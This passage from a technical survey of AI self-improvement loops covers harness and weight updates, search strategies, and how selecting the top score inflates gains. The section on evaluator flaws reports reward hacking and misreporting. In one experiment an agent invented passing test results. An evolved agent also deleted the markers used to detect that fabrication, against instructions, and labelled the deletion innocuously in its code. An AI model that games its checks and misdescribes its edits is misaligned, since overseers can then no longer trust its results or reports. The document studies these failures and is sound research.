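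Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, so the editor never improved. According to Li and colleagues, it reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system. A version without an archive reached 23%. The gap between 39% and 50% suggests that agents became better at editing agents, which the AIDE² run could not test. But these are final scores from separate runs, each with its own series of parents, so after the first few rounds the two kinds of editor were not starting from the same agents.

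| | AIDE² | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the changes | A separate agent that stays the same | The best version so far | A version from the archive |
| What the next round builds on | The version with the highest private grade | The version with the highest utility | Any version that can still edit code, with high scorers more likely |
| Length of the run | 99 proposals in 8 days | 15 rounds, about \$7,000 | 80 rounds in about 2 weeks |
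| Selection score | 0.703 to 0.778 | 17% to 53% | 20% to 50% |

The selection scores are not comparable between systems because SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine used different sets of SWE-bench tasks and different time limits, and AIDE² used other tasks altogether.

### Changing the harness or the weights

AIDE², SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine all left the model's weights unchanged. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) give practical reasons for this choice. Developers can revise a harness without retraining the model, even if they can access the model only through a company's API. They can also read the changes and compare versions directly.

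A change to the model or the harness lasts until someone replaces that part, so a harness change can outlast the model. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the evolved harness scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original harness scored 19.0%. An update to the old model's weights would not have directly helped the new one.

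The final AIDE² harness also worked with other models. On ALE-Bench, with \$20 per run, it raised the score of the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash to 1858, above the 1796 that the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored with the starting harness. This was partly because the starting harness broke down at this budget. In 48 runs, its prompts exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. On MLE-Bench, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

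*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that a harness tuned for one model can make another perform worse, because models differ in how they call tools and when they stop. It concludes that runtime checks and memory stores transfer much better than prompt wording fitted to one model.

Harness changes are easier to make than to test. An agent may write a new tool in one session, but testing whether it helps takes a run over dozens of tasks and yields little more than one score and some logs. Gradient-based training extracts much more information from each example, but it needs access to the weights and suitable hardware.

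The harness can also increase the computation needed for every later task, because the model has to process any instructions the harness adds. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an unrestricted search more than doubled the tokens (pieces of text) used per task, with almost no gain on outside benchmarks. AIDE²'s shorter prompts show that a search under a fixed budget can instead reduce the computation per task. A weight update usually leaves the computation per token unchanged.

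Developers can undo a change to the harness or the weights if they saved the previous version. Undoing one change among many is easier in a harness, where version control can remove a particular edit. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads each lesson across many weights that also serve other purposes. In a comparison in *WeAct* (2026), such fine-tuning lowered a model's scores by 11.6 points on a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning and by 15.2 points on one of instruction following.

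Repeated updates make a model forget more of what it learned. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model 3,000 facts. The model recalled 61.2% after training on all 3,000 together, but only about a fifth as many after learning them in sequence. Rehearsing earlier facts during the sequence raised this to about half.

Adapters reduce the problem by storing what the model learns in a small set of additional weights. Switching off every adapter in *WeAct* restores the model's original weights exactly. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses a detachable adapter for the same reason. This makes a weight change as easy to remove as a file, although the adapter is no easier to read than other weights.

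Harness edits can also break things that used to work, so *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) makes retaining reliable behaviour part of the goal. For example, a new filter that shortens tool output may remove an error message that another part of the harness needs. Shah and Kathrotia report that rewriting all parts of a harness at once produced an agent that did worse than the original on held-out terminal tasks. Removing an early edit can also break working behaviour if later edits depend on it.

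People can read a harness to see what each rule is supposed to do, but they may still not understand why the harness works. Finding out whether a rule has any effect takes an experiment. *Self-Harness* (2026), in which a fixed model edits its own harness, presents such changes as "recorded, testable, and reversible", and its method improved results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Yet the AIDE² researchers found their evolved agents complex and could not say which parts mattered. One new rule in the final agent looked like a safeguard against choosing a program that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks, they found that it had never changed a choice.

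Even this limited transparency is useful. Robeyns and colleagues rely on people being able to follow SICA's reasoning, actions and code. They expect greater risks if a system also updates its weights, and they think observation alone would then be inadequate.

### Changing both

A harness can help a model use what it knows, but it can do little to supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which one agent chooses between rewriting another agent's harness and training that agent's weights. One test was to classify Chinese criminal cases by charge, with 191 possible charges. Harness changes raised accuracy by 36.5 points to 50.0%, where it levelled off, and training the weights then raised it to 70.1%.

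This result is weaker evidence for weight training than it appears, because the rewards came from running the agent's programs on the same test cases used to measure the reported accuracy. Some of the extra 20 points may therefore come from fitting the model to those cases. Hebbar and colleagues also started training only after the harness had stopped improving, so the result does not show how much training alone would have raised accuracy.

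Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*. They started with one 35-billion-parameter model and a simple coding harness, and tested each kind of change alone and in combination. In the combined method, called Self-HPO, the model uses its own failures to propose six harness versions. The system keeps the best one, or the current harness if none beats it, and trains the model with that harness by reinforcement learning. The trained model then proposes the next harness changes based on tasks it never solved during training.

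| What changed | Average score on three coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Harness only | 60.1% |
| Weights only | 61.9% |
| Both, in two alternating rounds | 64.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, they also tested the two parts separately after the combined run. The final harness raised the untrained model from 61.0% to 64.5%, and the trained model scored 64.4% with the original harness. The two together reached 69.5%. This combined gain was 1.6 points larger than the sum of the separate gains, but repeated evaluations vary by about that much.

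The source of the changes mattered as much as their type. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the harness changes, harness-only improvement reached 63.5%, higher than reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning the model on Opus's solutions raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 4 points but lowered its scores on the other two benchmarks, leaving the average at 54.6%, below the untrained model's.

Self-HPO also changes its improver, since each round of training produces the model that writes the next harness. To test whether training makes the model better at writing harnesses, the researchers would have to compare its second round of proposed changes with the untrained model's. Their main ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, instead used Opus as the alternative proposer. With Opus, the final score on SWE-bench Verified was 71.6%, so the small model's own proposals still left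 room for improvement.

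## How candidates are proposed

A loop can keep only what its improver proposes, so even a perfect evaluator can't help if all the candidates are bad. Candidates come from three main sources. Gradient-based training computes a direction of change for every weight. Random search changes the system blindly and relies on the evaluator to sort good changes from bad. A language model can read the record of failures and write an edit to fix them.

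These sources differ in how much information they use from one trial. Suppose the coding agent fails a task because its file-editing tool overwrites line 41 instead of line 40. A random search uses only the score of 0. A language model can find the wrong line number in the log and correct the code that produced it. Gradient-based training cannot change the tool, because code has no gradient. But the language model's diagnosis may be wrong, and a plausible edit can easily make the agent worse. By contrast, a small enough gradient step reliably lowers the loss on the examples used to compute it.

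### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

Evolution strategies turn random changes into something close to a gradient step. The method makes $N$ copies of a model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original model toward the copies that did well and away from those that did badly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

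Here $\theta_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise for copy $i$, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, $R$ is the score and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The one-weight model from the discussion of gradients shows why this works. At $w = 1$, backpropagation gave a gradient of $-8$ for the loss. If the score is minus the loss and $\sigma = 0.1$, noise of $+1$ and $-1$ gives weights of 1.1 and 0.9, which score $-7.22$ and $-8.82$. The estimated slope of the score is $(-7.22 + 8.82)/(2 \times 0.1) = 8$, which is minus the gradient of the loss, as it should be. The match is exact because the loss is a parabola and the two weights are equally far from $w = 1$.

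Because the method needs only scores, it can train weights on test results that have no derivative. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the update converges to the true gradient for a broad class of scores, including some discontinuous ones, provided the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows.

A random change to a large model's weights is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient, the direction that helps most, because there are so many weights. A model with $d$ weights can change in $d$ perpendicular directions, and we can choose these so that one of them is the gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines of the angles between any change and these directions add up to 1. A random change is equally likely to point in any direction, so its expected squared cosine with the gradient is $1/d$. For 7 billion weights, the typical cosine is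 $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 1/84,000.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models of up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million weights, so the method had seemed impractical for language models. The paper's main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

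Random changes to the weights raised average accuracy across seven models from about 8% to 44%. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 29% with the same number of scored answers. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, while no reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5%. Reinforcement learning gets little useful feedback when a model almost never gives a right answer, but random changes to the weights may produce a copy that answers correctly.

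Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each one, so the tuning did not favour their method. But the accuracy results come from a single kind of puzzle, so they do not show that evolution strategies would outperform reinforcement learning on broader tasks.

### When every copy is worse than the original

A follow-up study, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), compared each copy with the model it came from on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. Part of the way through training, all 30 copies were usually worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. A loop that accepted a candidate only if it beat the current model would have rejected all 30.

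Their analysis splits an update into a useful part along the gradient and a useless part perpendicular to it. They rescale the scores in each round and absorb $1/\sigma$ into the learning rate $\alpha$. On a slope that is locally straight, the useful part then has an average length of $\alpha$, while the useless part has a typical length of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the useless part is about 15,000 times longer than the useful part. The model can still improve if moving that far in useless directions lowers its performance less than the useful part raises it.

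Averaging the copies makes this possible. The experiments used $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$, so the combined update moves the model about one-eleventh as far as the noise moves each copy. If the harm from moving grows with the square of the distance, it falls by a factor of about 120. The gain along the gradient is still half that of a typical good copy. Suppose such a copy gains 1 point from the useful part of its noise and loses 10 from the rest, leaving it 9 points worse than the original. The combined update gains 0.5 points and loses about 0.08, so the model improves.

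Two further experiments support this explanation. With much smaller noise, some copies did beat the original, but training progressed more slowly because the useful differences were too small to measure reliably. Moving a short distance toward the single best copy also worked, though less well than combining all 30.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-ES*, are more sceptical of random search over all the weights, because the useless parts of successive updates add up to a random walk that can carry a model far from its original weights. Their method uses several short GRPO runs to find up to ten helpful directions, then searches over combinations of them. For a model with half a billion weights, this leaves 960 numbers to search and raises the typical cosine between a random change and the best direction from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 31. They report modest gains over GRPO, with about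 1% better performance and 10% fewer gradient updates.

### Edits written after reading the failures

Most self-improvement loops that change a harness use a language model to propose candidates. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach directly with reinforcement learning. Its method rewrites an AI system's prompts while the weights stay fixed.

1. It picks a stored version of the system and runs it on a few training tasks.
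2. A language model reads what the system did, its scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler. It then rewrites one of the prompts.
3. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the score rises, it also scores the version on a separate validation set and stores it.
4. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the best average validation score.

The training tasks provide data for feedback, and the validation set for selection. The scores below come from a separate test set and are all for the model Qwen3 8B. A trial is one run of the system on one task, with the result scored. GRPO used 24,000 trials on each benchmark.

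| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
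| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA used most of its trials to score prompts on the validation set. It needed only 79 to 737 training trials to find its best prompts, which suggests that reading a failed trial provides far more useful information than a numerical score does.

GEPA's average lead of 6 points over GRPO comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, which both require searching for documents in several steps. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search was a single line that gave no advice, and GEPA replaced it with a page of instructions about looking for whatever the first search had missed. A prompt can easily supply that sort of advice, but it is less clear how it could supply mathematical skill. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME-2025, though only by about two of the 30 problems.

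The rewritten prompts also improved another model's scores. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### Which version to build on

Every edit starts from an existing version, and the simplest choice is the best version so far. Karpathy's autoresearch and the outer loop of AIDE² both work this way. Other methods store earlier versions and may return to a weaker one, so their history branches. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish methods in which a new version draws on several earlier lines of development.

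GEPA keeps any version that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another version makes it redundant. It then picks among these at random, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive because it solves a problem that no other prompt solves. On four of the benchmarks, this rule raised Qwen3 8B's average by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best version and 5.1 for keeping the top four. In one run that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, always editing the best version produced one good idea early but no further improvement over the rest of the budget.

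A variant of GEPA combines two versions of a system by taking prompts for different parts from separate lines of development. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive appears to matter even more, since the system gained 30 points on SWE-bench with it and only 3 without it. Without the archive, the system always built on its most recent version that could still edit code, even if that version had got worse, so one bad edit could hold back everything that followed. The test is good evidence that a loop needs a way to return to earlier versions. It does not show that an archive is better than returning to the best version so far, which would also have undone the bad edits.

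### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but a version that solves many tasks may still be a poor starting point for further changes. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the best score among each version's descendants in a finished run with the measure that the search had used to choose parents. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27, respectively.

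Their own system scores a version by the combined success rate of that version and all its descendants, which is the total number of tests passed divided by the total number taken. Suppose version A passes 25 of 50 tests and its two descendants pass 8 of 20 each. Their combined rate is 41 out of 90, or 46%. Version B passes only 20 of 50, but its two descendants pass 12 of 20 each, so their combined rate is 44 out of 90, or 49%. The search would favour B, even though A itself passes more tests.

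This measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, Wang and colleagues left out the version's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant.

For each version, the search draws a plausible success rate based on the passes and failures of that version's family, then edits the version with the highest draw. A family with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so the search sometimes picks it even when another family has a higher observed rate.

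The system also decides separately when to create a version and when to test an existing one. It creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions, with an average of 15 tests each. If every version took 60 tests, 800 tests would cover only 13 versions.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA each ran 800 tests and started from the same agent, which solved 40.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks out of 60. The difference in computation is more impressive, at 517 processor hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although some of it comes from running edits and tests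 in parallel.

A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improvement carried over to 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. The final agent solved 40.1% of these, up from 34.8% for the starting agent and about the same as the 39.6% solved by a leading agent designed by people. All three agents used the same model.

A family's members may do well because the version they descend from is better at editing agents, or only because it passed on better code. The family's success rate is not enough to tell which.

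### How much the search strategy matters

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated the choice of what to edit from the operations that do the editing, such as drafting a program, fixing a bug or improving a working solution. When they kept AIDE's operations and replaced its greedy search with more elaborate search methods, performance hardly changed. With better operations, the choice of search method did matter, and the best combination raised the share of machine-learning competitions in which the agent earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. They concluded that the operations had been the bottleneck.

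*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents that used the same model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. Each agent attempted each of 18 machine-learning research tasks three times. The scores below are average improvements over the starting code, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a task's metric.

| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
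|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Builds only on the best version so far | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program or fixes failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Pursues separate ideas in parallel | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances promising and neglected branches | 0.132 |

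The greedy climber nearly matched the best tree search and beat the other four agents. AIRA, from Toledo and colleagues, tied for last place. This doesn't necessarily contradict their findings, because the comparison replaced each agent's own code editor and removed some of its supporting parts, possibly including some of the better operations.

Zou and colleagues also measured the variety of each agent's attempts by grouping similar programs, and found almost no correlation with final performance (0.01). Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better, while those whose attempts scattered in many directions did slightly worse. But tasks differed enormously in how much improvement was possible, so pooling all the runs could have hidden a benefit of variety on some tasks.

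The researchers suggest that greedy search works well when many small edits help and gets stuck when few do. To test this, they built a seventh agent that started greedily and branched out once progress stalled. Autoresearch ranked first of the seven on tasks where many small edits help, but sixth on tasks where few do. The new agent averaged 0.208, higher than the other six. But the researchers designed it after studying results on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

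This explanation fits the other evidence reasonably well. Returning to earlier versions helped the Darwin Gödel Machine, which often damaged itself, and GEPA, which could get stuck after one good idea. There is less reason to return to earlier versions when most edits help a little.

AIDE² developed a similar mix without instructions to do so. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that AIDE²'s starting agent always edited the highest-scoring program. The final agent assigns each program to one of five strategies, such as conservative changes, aggressive rewrites or combining several models. At 70% of steps, it chooses a strategy by a rule that favours good past results but gives a bonus to strategies it has seldom tried. At the other 30%, it chooses at random, with better odds for strategies that have produced high scores. It then edits the best program assigned to the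 chosen strategy. Every five steps, it also revises the best program overall under a different strategy.

The new search policy may explain some of the final agent's gains, but the researchers did not test it separately from the shorter prompts. The outer loop that found this policy was itself greedy.

*ScienceFlow* (2026) leaves more of the choice of starting point to the model. After each stretch of work, the model decides whether to continue from its current files or restore an earlier set, and whether to keep its approach or change direction. The system won medals in 70.2% of the competitions in MLE-bench, 4.9 percentage points above the best previously reported result. It also has its own memory and its own way of allocating computing time, so its choice of starting points is only one possible reason for the improvement.

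### Training the proposer during the search

In all these searches, the language model that writes the edits has fixed weights, so it cannot learn a skill that its prompt does not convey. A hybrid search also trains the model on its own attempts during the search.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one problem at a time. The model proposes solutions, an evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the weights before the next batch. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but here a single excellent solution is worth more than many good ones. The method therefore weights each attempt in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ gives the best attempts a larger share. If one attempt scores 1.0 and three score 0.5, the best one gets 35% of the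 total weight at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$.

TTT-Discover used an openly available model to set new records on most of the problems its developers tried, in mathematics, programming contests, biology and low-level code for graphics processors. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. The training fits the model to one problem and isn't meant to help with others, so the lasting product is the solution.

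SIA, the loop that alternates between rewriting a harness and training weights, uses the same weighting when good attempts are rare. One of its tasks was to speed up a routine used to predict protein structures. Hebbar and colleagues report that harness changes alone reached a running time of 12,483 microseconds. Training the weights as well reduced it to 1,017, compared with a previous record of 1,161. On another task, cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity, the score rose from 0.241 with harness changes alone to 0.289 with both.

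The improvement on the gene task came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. The trained model proposed these lines, while the model rewriting the harness never did. Hebbar and colleagues present the lines as knowledge that no harness edit could reach, which is too strong, since a harness edit could have added the same two lines. Training also added to the total computation, so some of the gain may reflect extra attempts.

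*SIA-W* describes the same combination on the same three kinds of task. Compared with harness changes alone, weight updates added 16 percentage points on the legal classification task and 19% on the gene task, close to the 20 points and 20% that Hebbar and colleagues found. But the updates cut the running time of the graphics-processor code by only 19%, compared with 92% in the other paper. The 92% reduction was probably due largely to slow starting code, because the harness-only version in that experiment was more than ten times slower than the existing record.

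## What choosing the highest score does to the result

Most of these methods keep the candidate with the highest score, however the candidates were produced. This favours better candidates, but it also favours candidates whose scores are too high because of luck or a flaw in the evaluator.

### How far the best of n can move

In best-of-n sampling, a fixed model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The weights stay the same, but the returned answers follow a different probability distribution from the model's ordinary output. The usual measure of how far a new distribution $q$ lies from the original $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

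$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = E_{y \sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If selection removes two thirds of the model's output and leaves the rest in its old proportions, each remaining answer becomes three times as likely, and the divergence is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

For best-of-n, let an answer's rank $u$ be the share of the model's output that scores no higher. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by the derivative of $u^n$, which is $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is

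$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to about 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. The calculation assumes that no two answers share a score. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, choosing the better one can at most double its probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.7, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is so rare that $n$ samples are unlikely to contain a repeat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models, including those with continuous outputs.

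The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is never larger than $n$. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts will therefore be the best of 16 at most 16 times in a million. A self-improvement loop can raise a result's probability much more with the same number of candidates, because each round starts from the previous round's winner. Ten rounds that each keep the best of 16 can make a result up to $16^{10}$ (about a trillion) times as likely, while choosing once among 160 candidates can make it at most 160 times as likely.

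These limits concern how far selection can move the output. Whether the output gets better depends on what the score measures.

### The winner's curse

Even an unbiased score contains some error, and the highest of many scores tends to have a large positive error. When a loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, that score therefore overstates the candidate's quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

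Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how large the effect can be in what they call a null loop, where no proposal is better than the starting system. The loop scores the starting system and $N$ proposals once each, and accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current system's. The scoring errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Proposal $i$ gets in only if its score is the highest of the first $i+1$. Since all of these systems are equally good, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance is $1/(i+1)$. The expected number of acceptances from 99 proposals is

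$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the final score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the first. An unbiased test on separate tasks would show an average gain of zero.

If a coding agent solves about 40 of 100 tasks, the choice of tasks gives its score a standard deviation of about 5 points. In a null loop, where rewrites don't change the agent's ability, independent errors would therefore produce an average apparent gain of about 12 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, after 99 rewrites. Increasing the number of rewrites to 1,000 raises that gain only to 3.2 standard deviations. Testing on four times as many tasks halves both the standard deviation and the false gain.

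AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites. A null loop of that length would accept 4.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, and would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. The repeat runs accepted two and four, bringing the total to 13. If all three runs were equally long, three null loops would accept 12.6 on average.

The number of accepted changes is also a poor measure of success. A loop that finds one large improvement early may accept few others, because the new incumbent is hard to beat. The timing of the accepted changes is somewhat more informative. A null loop accepts most of its changes early and would accept only 1.3 on average from step 28 onward, whereas AIDE² accepted five. But one of those five was at step 28 itself, and choosing the cutoff after seeing the run makes the contrast look stronger than it is.

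The size of the gain doesn't rule out luck either. The grade rose by 0.075, and a null loop would produce a gain that large on average if the standard deviation between runs were about 0.03. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* does not report how much the grade varies between runs. The case that AIDE² improved its research agent therefore depends on the outside benchmarks.

The null loop is a reference point for real loops, which break its assumptions. Some of AIDE²'s rewrites crashed and received no grade, which slightly lowers the expected number of acceptances. Many real proposals are worse than the incumbent, which also lowers it. When every version attempts the same tasks, their errors are correlated, and if all the errors were identical, a null loop would accept nothing.

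### How much real loops overstate their gains

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect directly. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current one on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

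The final scores were 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the separate items with 16 selection items, but only 1 to 5 points above it with 256. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, the average reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, while accuracy on the separate items fell by 0.6 points.

These errors are large, but smaller than the null loop would produce. A score from 16 items has a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12 points, so 80 independent candidates would give a false gain of 24 to 30 points. The errors are smaller partly because rewrites of the same instruction get many of the same items right and wrong, and partly because few candidates were good enough to have a chance at the highest score. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction usually helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent.

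Harmful proposals make the accepted ones look better than they are. In an example from Hu and Tang, an edit that lowers true performance by one standard error still beats the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages about half a standard error, which is about 1.5 standard errors above its true effect.

A lucky incumbent can also block later improvements, because a new version has to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in". In tests with 16 items, when the incumbent had already won a selection, accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in, but the experiments did not isolate it as the cause.

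The problem also occurs with stronger models and more complex loops. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from the best program it had already found and gave it 16 validation items, validation scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's published results are not affected because they came from separate test sets.

A loop can choose well even when its score is overstated. Using more selection items raised the smaller Qwen model's real gain on the question-sorting task from 13.7 to 24.2 points. But GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of its validation set. The smaller set required fewer evaluations per program, so GEPA could try about ten times as many programs with the same total number of evaluations.

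The simplest way to detect the winner's curse is to score the winner again. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the researchers behind a system called Athanor re-evaluated 23 winning candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

### Useless changes that survive

An outer loop accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole. Suppose a candidate adds a search tool that helps the system solve five more tasks and a confusing instruction that makes it fail two it used to solve. The score rises by three tasks, so the loop keeps both changes.

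The safeguard against lucky scores in AIDE²'s final agent never changed a choice, so it is a useless addition of this kind. It lowers each leading program's score according to its distance from the median of the leading group, which keeps the programs in the same order. For example, if the penalty is a quarter of the distance, a program 4 points above the median drops to 3 points above it, and one 2 points above drops to 1.5, so the first still wins. Researchers can test a rule that only chooses among existing programs by replaying finished runs, which takes little compute. To test a change to the prompts or the search policy, they would have to run the agent again without that change.

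Selection does little to remove a useless rule once it is in the system. Deleting the rule doesn't change true performance, so the new version is accepted only if it gets a lucky score. Late in a run, that score has to beat the current best, which may also have been lucky. Harnesses therefore tend to accumulate parts that do nothing. A fixed budget limits this somewhat, because unnecessary instructions use computation that the agent could spend on more attempts.

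Gradient-based training assigns credit more finely because each weight has its own derivative. A penalty on large weights also shrinks those that do little to reduce the loss. A harness loop has no equivalent penalty unless its developers include size or cost in the score.

### When selection finds a flaw in the evaluator

Using more tasks reduces random errors in a loop's scores, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose one proposal in 100 exploits such a flaw and gets full marks. The chance that at least one such proposal appears is 15% among 16 candidates and 63% among 99. A loop that keeps the highest score will choose it over a lower-scoring proposal that doesn't exploit the flaw, even if no one intended that result.

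Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to modify an agent so that it would stop fabricating tool use, rather than to raise coding scores. With a very long prompt, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command to run tests, followed by invented results in which every test passed, without running anything.

Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it earned one point if its logs contained no fabricated tool use, and a second if it also used real tools in every call to the model. To detect fabrication, the agent's code added special markers to its record of each real tool call. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

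Over 150 rounds, the loop produced one agent that legitimately scored an average of 1.67 out of 2. The loop reached it by first improving the record of tool use and then trying several remedies, such as removing fabricated results from the model's output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still fabricated tool use. It had removed the log markers used to detect fabrication, despite instructions not to change them. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. A rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one over the first.

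The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent them entirely, because the check depended on markers in code that the agents could edit.

Additional tests do not help if they share the same flaw. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. The evaluator marked the target as reached once the robot entered a sphere around it, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. It never completed the real task in 123 rounds.

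### Why reward hacking fell in AIDE²

AIDE² produced the opposite result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* measured reward hacking on tasks that were not used for selection. Each research agent tried to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics processor, in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in the isolated test but either crashed during training or kept less than half of the speed-up.

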